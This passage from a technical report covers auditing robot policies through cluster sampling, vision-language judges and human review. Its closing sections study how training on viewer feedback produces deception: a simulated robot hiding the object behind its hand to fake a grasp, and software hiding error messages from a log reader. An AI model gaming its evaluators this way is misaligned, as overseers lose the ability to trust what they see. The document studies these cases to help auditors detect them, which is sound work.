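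| Cluster | (N_h / N)² | p_h(1 − p_h) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.3600 | 0.0196 | 0.00706 |
| Slow | 0.0625 | 0.0384 | 0.00240 |
| Edge | 0.0100 | 0.2500 | 0.00250 |
| Missed | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.01196. Dividing by the five clips per cluster and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. With 20 clips drawn at random from the whole set, the standard error would be √(0.122 × 0.878 / 20), or 7.3 points. Matching the stratified sample would take about 45 random clips.

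The Direct cluster contributes more than half of the variance, although its purity is 98%. The Edge cluster is as mixed as possible, but it holds only a tenth of the episodes. An auditor who takes most of the clips from the most confusing-looking cluster may learn a lot about that cluster but little about the overall rate.

The auditor also can't compute that 4.9-point standard error, because it depends on the true failure shares. The usual substitute is to use the shares seen in the sample, which is unreliable when failures are rare. With five clips from each cluster, there is about a 74% chance that no failure appears in the Direct or Slow clips. Both clusters then add nothing to the computed variance, and the computed standard error is at most about 2.4 points, half the true one. If a single Direct clip does show a failure, it adds 12 points to the estimate. So the auditor will usually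 get an estimate that looks precise but is a little too low, and occasionally one that is far too high. With samples this small, it is safer to report the bounds for each cluster next to the estimate.

### How many clips from each cluster

Drawing the same number from every cluster is simple, but it has a cost that the comparison of 4.9 with 7.3 hides. It does well only because the failure shares in the example differ so much between clusters. If the clusters had nothing to do with the verdict, so that 12.2% of every cluster failed, five clips from each would do worse than 20 from the whole set:

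| How the auditor picks 20 clips | Standard error, failure shares as in the example | Standard error, 12.2% failing in every cluster | Failure rate still possible if all 20 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole set | 7.3 points | 7.3 points | 13.9% |
| 5 from each cluster | 4.9 | 9.7 | 27% |
| In proportion to size (12, 5, 2, 1) | 4.8 | 7.3 | 13.9% |
| By size and spread (8, 5, 5, 2) | 4.3 | 8.1 | 19% |

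The last column gives a 95% bound for some other policy that passed every clip. With five clips per cluster, the bound is as high as 27% because only five of the 20 clips come from the cluster with most of the episodes.

Sampling in proportion to cluster size therefore looks like the best default. In this example, it does slightly better than equal numbers if the clusters are informative, and no worse than ordinary random sampling if they aren't. However, it takes only one clip from the Missed cluster, which isn't enough to estimate how much verdicts vary there. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) gives two samples per group as the minimum.

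The split by size and spread adapts a rule from *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026), which covers retesting an AI system's skills after its underlying model changes. The rule reserves two draws for each group, then divides the rest in proportion to N_h × σ_h, where N_h is the group's size and σ_h is the standard deviation within it. For pass or fail verdicts, σ_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), so larger and more mixed clusters get more clips. The paper's method estimates σ_h from separate data and sets it to at least 0.10, so that a group can't seem perfectly uniform by chance. An auditor could take rough values from an earlier version of the policy. The table uses the true values, so it makes this option look somewhat better than it would be in practice.

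Groups can be uninformative. The paper on CPU simulation estimates how a processor will perform by simulating a few short stretches of a program instead of the whole run. Grouping the stretches by which blocks of code they executed gave wider margins of error than plain random sampling for about half the programs. For one of these, the compiler gcc, the margin exceeded 70% in one case. Grouping the stretches by measured performance instead kept most margins below 10%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) found no improvement from stratified sampling on a well-known set of handwritten digits.

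For an audit, this suggests clustering on features closely tied to whether an episode passes or fails. The cup's final position is probably more useful than fifty joint angles. But using only a few features that define success will hide any fault nobody thought of, so it may be best to keep two sets of clusters, one based on these few features to estimate the failure rate and another based on many features to look for unexpected faults.

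### Do members of a cluster get the same verdict?

There is very little direct evidence on how well one episode of a robot policy represents its cluster. Ideally, a study would cluster whole episodes without using the verdicts, have people judge every episode, and report the purity of each cluster. The available studies each do part of this.

The most careful measurement comes from ordinary software. Zahalka, Goševa-Popstojanova and Zemerick (2010), in *Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting Distinction Between Failing and Passing Executions*, ran four programs on large sets of tests. They described each run by how many times it called each function, and clustered the runs without using the results. Then they counted how many failing runs had landed in clusters with no passing runs. They call this share fail-purity:

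fail-purity = failures in clusters where everything fails / all failures

Fail-purity is stricter than verdict purity. In the shelf example, only the 50 Missed failures count, so fail-purity is 50/122, or 41%, although the average verdict purity is 92.8%. Fail-purity is more useful for finding failures, because the other 59% of failures share a cluster with episodes that pass.

Zahalka and colleagues found that fail-purity depended mostly on the program. In their controlled experiment with two programs, the choice of program accounted for 98% of the variation and the number of faults for under 2%. Fail-purity was higher for a 400-line text-processing program than for a 6,200-line one written for the European Space Agency. It was low for two larger programs with more complicated faults, and gcc, with 300,000 lines, had one of the lowest values in the study. The team set the number of clusters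 at 30% of the number of tests, so clusters averaged just over three runs each, but failures still shared clusters with passes.

The values don't carry over to a robot's motion, which is not a list of function calls. But the result is a reason not to assume that purity measured on one task will hold for another, or that small clusters must be pure.

Impure clusters can still help to find failures. Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski, in *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles*, reported that choosing software runs from clusters found failures more effectively than simple random sampling. Likewise, in the shelf example, four random clips from the whole set would include none from the Missed cluster about 81% of the time, whereas taking one clip from each cluster always includes one.

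Among robotics papers, *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing how well one episode represents its cluster. It clusters short stretches of many runs, using values from inside the policy's network, and draws each cluster as a circle linked to what the robot did next. The circle's colour shows the share of runs passing through it that succeeded. Clicking the circle opens the videos of all those runs, starting at the relevant moment, so the user doesn't have to rely on one example.

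A circle can be half red and half green without being a mixed cluster. If nearly every run passed through "reach for the cup", the success share there would be close to the policy's overall success rate even if every reach were perfect. Bauer and colleagues point out that the cause of a failure can also lie several steps before the behaviour that immediately precedes it. Because one run passes through several circles, the stratified formula can't be used to add them up.

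By default, their display also hides any path that fewer than 2% of runs took. With the 60 runs per task in their user study, it would hide a path that only one run took (1.7%). This filter keeps the picture readable for someone deciding which demonstrations to collect next, but an auditor should switch it off.

In that study, 18 people looked at runs of a real robot arm on three tasks and decided what extra training data would help most. When they could choose between the graph and an ordinary video browser, 16 chose the graph. Participants rated the work as taking 37.6% less effort with the graph, but their decisions were about as good with either tool, and they were no more confident with the graph. Nobody measured whether people would have judged the members of a cluster alike.

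Some figures that look like verdict purity measure something else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could check the "falling into lava" pattern automatically by looking for a reward of −1 near the end of each trajectory, which is almost a pass or fail verdict. But they used 90% as the threshold for choosing which clusters to describe, so it is not an average over all ten. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* reports a "cluster precision", which measures how closely each cluster matches one of eight failure types in an expert list. Every episode there is a failure, so pass or fail purity would be 100% for any clustering.

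*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets people judge whole clusters at once. A user draws loops around groups of similar states on a map and ranks the groups, which ranks every state in one group above every state in another. On one task, simulated users needed 1,330 seconds of labelling to reach the performance that took 3,345 seconds when comparing single states. On a second task, the times were 1,800 and 12,489 seconds. Some groups mixed states that should have been ranked differently, so some labels were wrong, while the single-state labels had no errors. These errors evidently did not prevent training from reaching the same performance, but they matter more in an audit.

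### Checking a cluster before trusting its clip

Because there is so little evidence on purity, the auditor has to test each cluster. An easy first step is to plot the signals of every member in pale grey and draw the filmed episode over them in a strong colour. Each written criterion should have its own plot, with its limit marked. The plots should use real time, since time warping would hide a missed deadline.

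If the coloured line runs through the middle of a narrow grey band from start to finish, the episode is typical on at least that signal. If the band splits in two, the coloured line can follow only one branch, so the episode doesn't represent the other. In the Edge cluster, for example, a plot of the cup's height would show 100 lines rising together to the height of the shelf, after which half stay there and half drop to the floor. Single grey lines that cross a limit are also worth checking, but they are easy to miss in a cluster with 600 members, so a program should count them.

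The overlay shows only what the log contains, so the next step is to watch the medoid, the member farthest from it, and several random members. If the verdicts differ, the cluster is too coarse for one clip to represent it. If they agree, the cluster may still contain rare failures. Five random clips from the Edge cluster, which is evenly mixed, would include both verdicts about 94% of the time. Failures are rarer in the other two clusters, and five clips would include one only about 19% of the time for Slow and 10% for Direct. To find rare failures, the auditor still needs to search for violations of a specific requirement or watch many more clips.

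When verdicts within a cluster differ, the auditor should look for something in the log that separates the passes from the failures, and split the cluster by it. De Moura and colleagues split their clusters by grouping the paths' first points and last points separately. They then merge any two pieces whose medoids are closer than the sum of the pieces' spreads, where a piece's spread is the average distance of its members from its medoid. Grouping the Edge episodes by the cup's final position would separate the standing cups from the fallen ones.

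Sometimes a requirement suggests how to split a cluster. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a robot to a user's wishes without retraining it. If a wish depends on colour and the robot's existing clusters don't, the system divides "pick" into "pick red" and "pick blue". An auditor could likewise check, for each written criterion, whether the clusters can separate passes from failures.

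Splitting the Edge cluster into two pure halves and watching five clips from each would lower the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the Direct cluster. Splitting can also produce too many clusters to review. He and colleagues' coarsest grouping of Walker2D episodes had 445 clusters, so watching two clips from each could mean watching up to 890 of the 1,543 episodes. An auditor estimating a failure rate can reasonably merge very small clusters with their neighbours first, as the paper on monitoring classification models does with its smallest groups. An auditor looking for new kinds of failure should still watch episodes that form their own clusters separately.

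A split needs a test on new clips because the auditor wrote its rule after seeing the results. The auditor should write the rule down, apply it to the whole cluster, and draw new random episodes from both sides of the split. If the rule "the cup ends below the height of the shelf" sorts those episodes correctly, a program can apply it to all 1,000 episodes. The program would count the 50 fallen cups in the Edge cluster exactly, and probably find some of the 22 failures in the Direct and Slow clusters that no medoid would have shown.

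## Vision-language models as additional viewers

Even if an auditor samples well from clusters, nobody watches most of the 1,000 episodes. A vision-language model, called a judge in this role, can view them all. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) timed a judge with 27 billion parameters at about 0.26 seconds per episode on one graphics card. That comes to 19 cents per 1,000 episodes, excluding the cost of fetching and decoding the video. At that speed, a judge could process 9,000 walking episodes in under 40 minutes, while a person would need 50 hours. The judge also processes each episode separately, so a long run of good clips can't make it less likely to report a bad one, as can happen with people.

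The value of those savings depends on how often the verdicts are right, which varies a lot with what the judge has to detect.

### From frames to a verdict

*OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) includes the full instructions for its judge, OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 receives a text description of the task and 32 evenly spaced frames in order. It must return a pass or fail, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. It may pass an episode only if the robot fully completed the task.

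Other judges have different inputs and outputs. RoboJev receives ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other camera, and returns only a probability of success. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system in which a model first splits the task into parts. For a humanoid that must push a package to a target, the parts include walking to the package, standing behind it and making contact. The judge then gives each part a score from 0 to 1 and a reason, so a person can see where the episode went wrong.

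### What falls between the frames

If a judge receives n evenly spaced frames from an episode lasting T seconds, the gap between frames is T/(n − 1). An event that lasts d seconds, where d is shorter than the gap, may fall entirely between two frames. If it is equally likely to happen at any time, the probability of that is

1 − d(n − 1)/T

The judge in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* receives 20 frames per episode. A full episode of the walk task lasts 20 seconds, so the frames are 1.05 seconds apart. For an episode of that length:

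| Frames | Gap between frames | Chance of missing a 0.25-second event | Chance of missing a 1-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7 s | 96% | 85% |
| 10 | 2.2 s | 89% | 55% |
| 20 | 1.05 s | 76% | 5% |
| 32 | 0.65 s | 61% | 0% |

Catching the quarter-second event with certainty would take 81 frames. Missing the moment itself matters less if the event leaves a trace, since a dropped cup is still on the floor in the last frame. The judge is more likely to miss a brush against a patient's arm, or a drop that the robot quickly corrects. Widely spaced frames can also misrepresent a gait. At 1 metre per second, a person takes a little over a second to complete a stride, so frames 1.05 seconds apart could show the legs in nearly the same position every time and make a normal walk look like a slide.

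One remedy is to let the judge request more evidence when the first frames are ambiguous. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan et al., 2026) did this when using GPT-6.1 Sol to label 2,301 episodes of real robots. The model requested extra frames for 60% of episodes and close-ups for 30%. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) has a model describe 32 frames before it receives the task, so that it is less likely to report what should have happened instead of what did. For longer clips, the system then adds up to 16 frames near disputed moments. The system was designed for computer-generated videos, but an auditor could do much the same with a state log by adding frames where a robustness score is lowest.

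### Checking verdicts against known outcomes

Wu and Gao tested their judge on 100 videos of real robots that people had already labelled, half as successes and half as failures. Its verdict matched the human label on 78 videos. It passed 33 of the 50 successes (a recall of 0.66) and rejected 45 of the 50 failures (a specificity of 0.90).

With those rates, the judge's pass rate would be a very poor estimate of a good policy's success rate. If a policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 episodes, the judge would pass about 627 of the successes and 5 of the failures, for a pass rate of 63%. The auditor can correct for this:

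success rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The estimated success rate is 0.532/0.56, or 95%. But 50 successes are too few to measure recall precisely. If the true recall were 0.75, which is well within the uncertainty, the same pass rate would imply a success rate of 82%.

Ranking policies is easier, because a judge that is equally strict with all of them can still put them in the right order. Wu and Gao used their judge to score generated videos of seven policies, and the resulting success rates correlated at 0.85 with those people recorded on real robots. A ranking is of little help to an auditor who has to approve or reject a single policy.

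*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It tests 13 models on 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, using the outcome labels that came with them. Models are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 0.50, however many of the clips are failures. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77.

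Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a model, because one that labels nearly every clip a failure will score well when most of the clips are failures. RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialist models, is an example. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which about 80% of the clips were failures. On FailBench's 60 clips from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures correctly, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

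The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures all did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Each also scored below the general model it was built from, though for two of them the difference was negligible. One of those two, Guardian, beat its base model on the two sets of clips its developers had released, but scored 0.60 to the base model's 0.64 on the other eleven. An auditor should therefore be wary of a specialist judge whose only published test uses its developers' own clips.

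### Contact, again

Scores varied widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.90 on one set of everyday manipulation tasks, but no model scored above 0.60 on 124 clips of people steering a robot arm to assemble parts on a board. The average on those clips was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges do well when success is visible in how an object moved, and poorly when it depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated. They base this partly on reading examples, since nobody has sorted all the clips by the kind of evidence needed to judge them.

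It also isn't clear that people would do better. The labels on the assembly clips came with the recordings, and the study didn't measure how often a new human viewer could infer them from the video. If people can't infer them either, a better judge won't help, and the auditor needs more informative evidence.

A closer view helps a little. In a follow-up test, Navasardyan and colleagues had a model draw a box around the part of the frame that would decide the outcome, then cropped the video to it. Gemini's average rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Even the best run on the assembly clips reached only 0.65.

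FailBench did not include the newest models, but contact-heavy assembly still seems difficult for them. RoboGrade includes clips from the same assembly source, and its 11 judges, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted a quality score from 0 to 5. On the assembly clips, every judge was off by more than a point on average.

Judges can also err in opposite directions. Wu and Gao's judge was too strict. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning written by Gemma-4-31B, a strong open model in FailBench, and found that it tended to assume success unless it found proof of failure. On one failed stacking attempt, it ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another episode, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two others showed them on the table, and the model answered that the robot had succeeded. Written reasoning makes a verdict easier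 to check, but the reasoning can also be wrong. When the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl.

### A robot the judge has not met

Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 episodes. He tested it on new recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost arm included in the training data, and on 459 episodes from laboratories and robots that were not in that data. The table gives RoboJev's balanced accuracy, along with results for the model it was built from and for two general models that received only four frames.

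| Judge | Frames from main camera | Known robot (268 episodes) | New laboratories and robots (459 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model it was built from | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The extra training raised the score by 7 points on the known robot but did not raise it elsewhere. The general models also did much worse on the second set, so those episodes are probably harder to judge, and unfamiliarity explains only part of RoboJev's drop. Chen also looked at test results while developing the model, so the reported scores may be somewhat too high.

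Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the judge's probability threshold for passing an episode. It is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. RoboJev's AUROC fell from 0.993 on the known robot to 0.890 on the new ones, where the model it was built from scored 0.900.

The probabilities also became less reliable. Chen found that the average gap between them and the share of episodes that succeeded grew from 3 percentage points to 15. On the new robots, RoboJev's probabilities were often too low. An auditor who wants to use a cut-off, such as passing everything above 90%, needs labelled clips of the robot under audit to set it.

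Some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 clips that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and the person could not tell the outcome in 65 of them. RoboJev got 93% of the other 135 right. It also returns a probability for the unclear clips, but that number doesn't distinguish a hidden outcome from a borderline one. The human raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* could flag a clip as unjudgeable, and a model acting as a judge should have the same option.

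### Harm and repeated attempts

A pass or fail verdict also leaves out how the robot got there. In RoboGrade, 39% of successful episodes included a harmful event such as a collision or spill, a repeated attempt at some step, or both. Navasardyan and colleagues asked the 11 judges about each of these separately. Harm could be absent, minor or severe, and repeats could number none, one or two, or at least three. With three categories, balanced accuracy is the average share right in each, and guessing gives 33%. These are the three best judges:

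| Judge | Task completed | Severity of harm | Number of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.7% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 54.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 84.2% | 51.9% | 52.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was right on more than 93% of the clips without harm, but on only about a third of those with severe harm. This pattern is poorly suited to an audit, where finding severe harm matters most.

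Strict marking lowered these numbers. A judge also had to time each event to within about three seconds, so a spill reported at the wrong time counted as an error. The reference labels are imperfect too, because GPT-6.1 Sol wrote them and people reviewed only about half, so the study excluded OpenAI's models from the comparison.

RoboGrade's quality score combines the answers. A completed task starts at 5 points, and an incomplete one starts at 4 times the share of steps the robot completed. Severe harm subtracts 2 points and minor harm half a point, with smaller deductions for repeats and for ending in a state from which the robot could not recover. A robot that finishes the task but does severe harm can therefore score 3, the same as one that harmlessly completes three-quarters of the steps. An auditor should therefore keep the parts separate, as with robustness scores.

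### Frames with state values

Some of these errors come from asking a judge for something that isn't in the pictures. Speed is hard to estimate from 20 still frames, and contact force is impossible to read from them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* therefore recommends giving a judge the velocity if the task is about speed.

The paper doesn't directly test whether it helps to show the judge state values as well as frames, though the idea sounds sensible. It is one of five changes that the paper's system, ERA-U, makes to RDA. On four robot-arm tasks, ERA-U's policies had a success rate 21 percentage points higher than RDA's (95% interval 11 to 32), but the other four changes could account for all of that. They include a finer rating scale and a different rule for choosing which checkpoint to evaluate. The paper's appendix tests 30 design choices, but showing states to the judge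 isn't among them. A higher success rate would also be only indirect evidence that the judge had become more accurate.

The results for RDA support the reverse step, adding video to numerical data. An earlier system that used only reward statistics produced a humanoid that threw the package at its target. RDA's judge works from video, where a throw is obvious, and its humanoid pushed the package as instructed. However, Lee and colleagues measured how well policies followed instructions by having another model, GPT-4.1, rate videos. If the humanoid had pushed far too hard, neither the judge nor GPT-4.1 would have had the evidence to detect it.

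The robot-narration test by Wang and Liang's team doesn't settle the question either, because the system received the internal readings and the task plan together. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, which could have allowed a cleaner comparison, but its judges received only images and the instruction.

The missing experiment is to run one judge twice on the same clips, with and without the state values, and compare both sets of verdicts with independently established outcomes. Until someone does this, it makes sense to have a program check any purely numerical requirement.

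Having one judge see only the video frames is also useful, because a judge that receives the log may repeat the log's errors. When the frames-only judge disagrees with a check of the log, one of them must be wrong, and the auditor knows where to look.

### Dividing the work with people

A judge can screen every episode and flag those it marks as failures, so that people watch only the flagged episodes and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 episodes and the judge has the recall and specificity that Wu and Gao measured. It would flag 368 episodes, including 45 of the 50 real failures. If people watched all 368 and another 100 chosen at random from the rest, they would see at least 45 failures. If they watched 468 random episodes instead, they would see about 23. As with other selected clips, it is best to mix the flagged episodes with the random ones and hide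 the judge's verdict.

The random share allows an estimate of the failure rate among the 632 episodes that the judge passed. If none of its 100 episodes is a failure, that rate is probably below 3%, or about 19 failures. Adding the 45 failures already found puts the overall failure rate below about 6.4%, assuming that people judge the clips correctly. On a task like the assembly clips, where the judge does little better than guess, screening would save almost no review work.

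RoboGrade's own labels came from a similar division of work between a model and people. People reviewed episodes if the model had marked a label as uncertain, or if its labels contradicted each other or the original dataset. They also audited a random sample of 400 episodes with none of these problems, and changed at least one label in 10% of them. Only this audit makes it possible to estimate label quality in the roughly 1,150 episodes that nobody reviewed. If the same rate holds there, more than 100 of them still have a label that a reviewer would have changed.

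Having two vision-language models judge every episode and sending people only the disagreements reduces the amount of human review, but it misses the episodes where both models make the same mistake. In FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B were each wrong on about a quarter of the clips, and both were wrong on 27% of the clips that at least one of them misjudged. That is roughly 630 disagreements and 230 shared errors, compared with about 140 shared errors if the two models' mistakes had been unrelated.

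Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. All 11 models were wrong on the same 59 clips, excluding two others that called almost everything a failure. A majority vote of the best three models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Models can also share errors when one has learned from another. RoboJev's training included more than 10,000 episodes labelled by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so its agreement with either of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

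Replacing one of the models with a person helps if the person makes different mistakes. But two people who compared pairs of RoboGrade videos sometimes missed brief harm and repeated attempts, which were also hardest for the judges.

Suppose that of 50 failures, 10 happen behind the robot's arm, where neither the person nor the model can see them. Each viewer also misses 5 of the 40 visible failures, so each misses 15 of the 50, or 30%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same 4 or 5 failures. Here, both miss about 11, including the 10 hidden ones.

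A person who checks a random sample of the passes that both models agreed on may catch errors the models share. But they would not catch the 10 hidden failures if they watch the same video. At least some of the checks have to use other evidence, such as a second camera or the contact forces in the log.

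## What changes when the viewer's verdict shapes the policy

An audit alone doesn't change the policy. The auditor will miss failures that happen behind the robot's arm, but missing them doesn't make them more common. They can become more common when a team uses the verdicts to train the policy, choose among several policies, or rewrite the reward, because each of these favours policies that look right in the views and signals the team checks.

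Suppose a team trains 100 policies to pick up a cup. Five succeed, five only appear to succeed from the camera's angle, and 90 visibly fail. An auditor who checks one of the 100 at random has a 5% chance of passing a fake. If the team instead keeps one of the ten that look right, it has a 50% chance of keeping a fake. The risk is higher because choosing by appearance removes all the visible failures and none of the hidden ones, even though the viewer judges equally well in both cases.

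Training can also make hidden failures more common. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever earns approval. Holding a hand in front of a cup so that it appears to grip the cup is much easier than actually gripping it, so training may well find the fake first. Once that earns full marks, nothing pushes the policy towards a real grip. Logged signals have the same weakness. If a program checks grip force once per action, a policy that squeezes too hard only between checks will still pass.

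### Learning from comparisons of short clips

The best-known experiment with this kind of loop is by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained policies without using the environment's own reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improved it using rewards from a second neural network, the reward predictor.
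2. A program showed a person pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called them equal, or answered that they couldn't tell.
3. The reward predictor trained on those answers.

The predictor gives every step a number. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of those numbers over the two clips, then

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A lead of 1 for the first clip means a 73% chance that the person prefers it, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the predictor to make the answers people gave as likely as possible. The team also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

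For the standard tasks, most of the viewers were contractors. They read a short description of the task, took three to five seconds over each pair, and had instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip. The researchers themselves gave the feedback for the last three behaviours in this table:

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the true reward |
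| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear progress on most, but no completed level in Q*bert |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running robot moving on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the episode |

The results with human feedback come from a single training run per task, so small differences from the results with the true reward mean little. The backflip is still impressive, because it is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, reports that the comparisons took less than an hour, while a hand-written reward took two hours to write and produced a less elegant backflip.

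In that hour, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The 900 pairs contained at most about 45 minutes of video, or 1% of the total, and the predictor scored the rest. A viewer's judgements of a small amount of video, including mistaken ones, can therefore shape a great deal of behaviour.

The predictor can also mispredict the viewer's verdict. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps because viewers can see such behaviour and mark it down.

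Collecting more comparisons doesn't help with problems viewers can't see. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, and the team removed those penalties because torque is invisible on video. That made sense for an experiment about human preferences, but nothing in such training discourages a policy from straining its motors. An auditor should expect to find the resulting problems in the log rather than the video.

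### The hand in front of the camera

The OpenAI post also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Viewers approved, which reinforced the behaviour.

Hand positions that happened to look like a grasp won more comparisons, and training made those positions more frequent. This explanation doesn't require the program to have had any idea of a camera or a viewer. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems mislead people, makes the same point about this robot. Dharna and colleagues trace the problem to the single viewpoint.

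Collecting more of the same feedback could correct the Pong policy but not this one, because the predictor had accurately learned the viewers' mistaken judgments of the grasp. The team instead added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. OpenAI says this dealt with the problem, but gives no success rates from before or after. The lines also wouldn't help viewers judge properties other than depth, such as grip force.

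### When the viewer sees only part of the scene

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general analysis of feedback from people who can see only part of a scene. Let G be an episode's true return, and G_obs the return a viewer would estimate from the visible part. The viewer chooses between episodes by the formula above, with G_obs in place of G. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the policy with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G.

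The viewer can be wrong in either direction:

- overestimation = G_obs − G, or zero if that is negative
- underestimation = G − G_obs, or zero if that is negative

Both failure modes are defined by comparing a policy with the one that has the highest average true return. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the viewer overestimates its return more on average and also estimates a higher average return for it. It shows *overjustification* if the viewer underestimates its return less on average but its average true return is lower. Overjustification is less obviously a fault because the viewer ends up better informed, but the policy gives up real performance to make its success visible.

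An invented example shows both. A robot arm has to pick up a cup, which is worth 10 points. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, the viewer can see the cup on the table, but when it succeeds, the hand hides the cup. The viewer can't distinguish a successful grasp from a hand held in front of the cup, and in both cases puts the chance that the arm has the cup at q. The arm can also turn a cup it has picked up towards the camera, which removes all doubt but takes extra time and loses 1 point.

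| What the arm does | True average | Viewer's estimate if q = 0.8 | Viewer's estimate if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp the cup | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Holds its hand in front of the cup | 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Tries to grasp it, then shows it to the camera | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

With a trusting viewer (q = 0.8), training selects the fake. This is deceptive inflation, because the average overestimation rises from 0 to 8 and the estimated return from 4.8 to 8. With a more suspicious viewer (q = 0.5), training selects the arm that shows off the cup. This is overjustification, because the average underestimation falls from 3 to 0 but the true return drops from 6 to 5.4. Training switches between the two at q = 0.54. No value of q makes it select the plain grasp, so telling viewers to be more sceptical would only replace deceptive inflation with overjustification, a milder fault.

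Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur under certain conditions. What the viewer sees must depend only on the true state, without random noise. The truly best policy must also not be among those the viewer rates highest, and training must have picked a policy that isn't truly best. The reason is simple arithmetic. Averaged over episodes,

estimated return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

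The policy selected in training has a higher estimated return but a lower true return than the best policy. That is possible only if overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. The theorem doesn't give the size of either change, so the loss could be trivial in some tasks.

The paper's own examples involve a program that installs software while a person reads its log. Training favours either hiding error messages or printing long logs that nobody wants, depending on how trusting the reader is. In small simulations with an artificial reader, the behaviour switched almost exactly where the theory predicted.

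Lang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by building the reader's beliefs into the calculation that infers the reward. In three of four small tests, this produced the truly best policy where the usual method had not, though they attribute one of the three to luck. The fix requires knowing what the reader believes on seeing each log. Even then, two different rewards can sometimes lead to the same feedback, in which case no calculation can determine which is correct.

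The theory also assumes that viewers don't know which policy they are watching. A viewer who knew exactly how the policy behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would estimate its return correctly on average. In the cup example, this viewer would know that the fake never holds the cup and would give it no credit. Real viewers can come closer to this if they see evidence from outside the loop, such as a second camera angle.

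### Developers who tune the reward

The same kind of loop runs more slowly when a developer writes a reward, trains a policy, watches what it does and adjusts the reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Researchers behind eight of the publications told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and in all eight cases they had used trial and error.

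Developers probably caught the worst faults by watching the results. Knox and colleagues found no cars that drove in circles to collect reward, and suggest that developers would have noticed and fixed such behaviour. But less visible faults remained. For seven of the nine publications that allowed the comparison, a drive that crashes halfway had a higher return than leaving the car parked.

The team then asked how often a car could crash before each reward scored leaving it parked above driving it. Even the strictest reward would still score driving higher if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. A developer can't see this fault by watching a few drives. One of the nine publications was about a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

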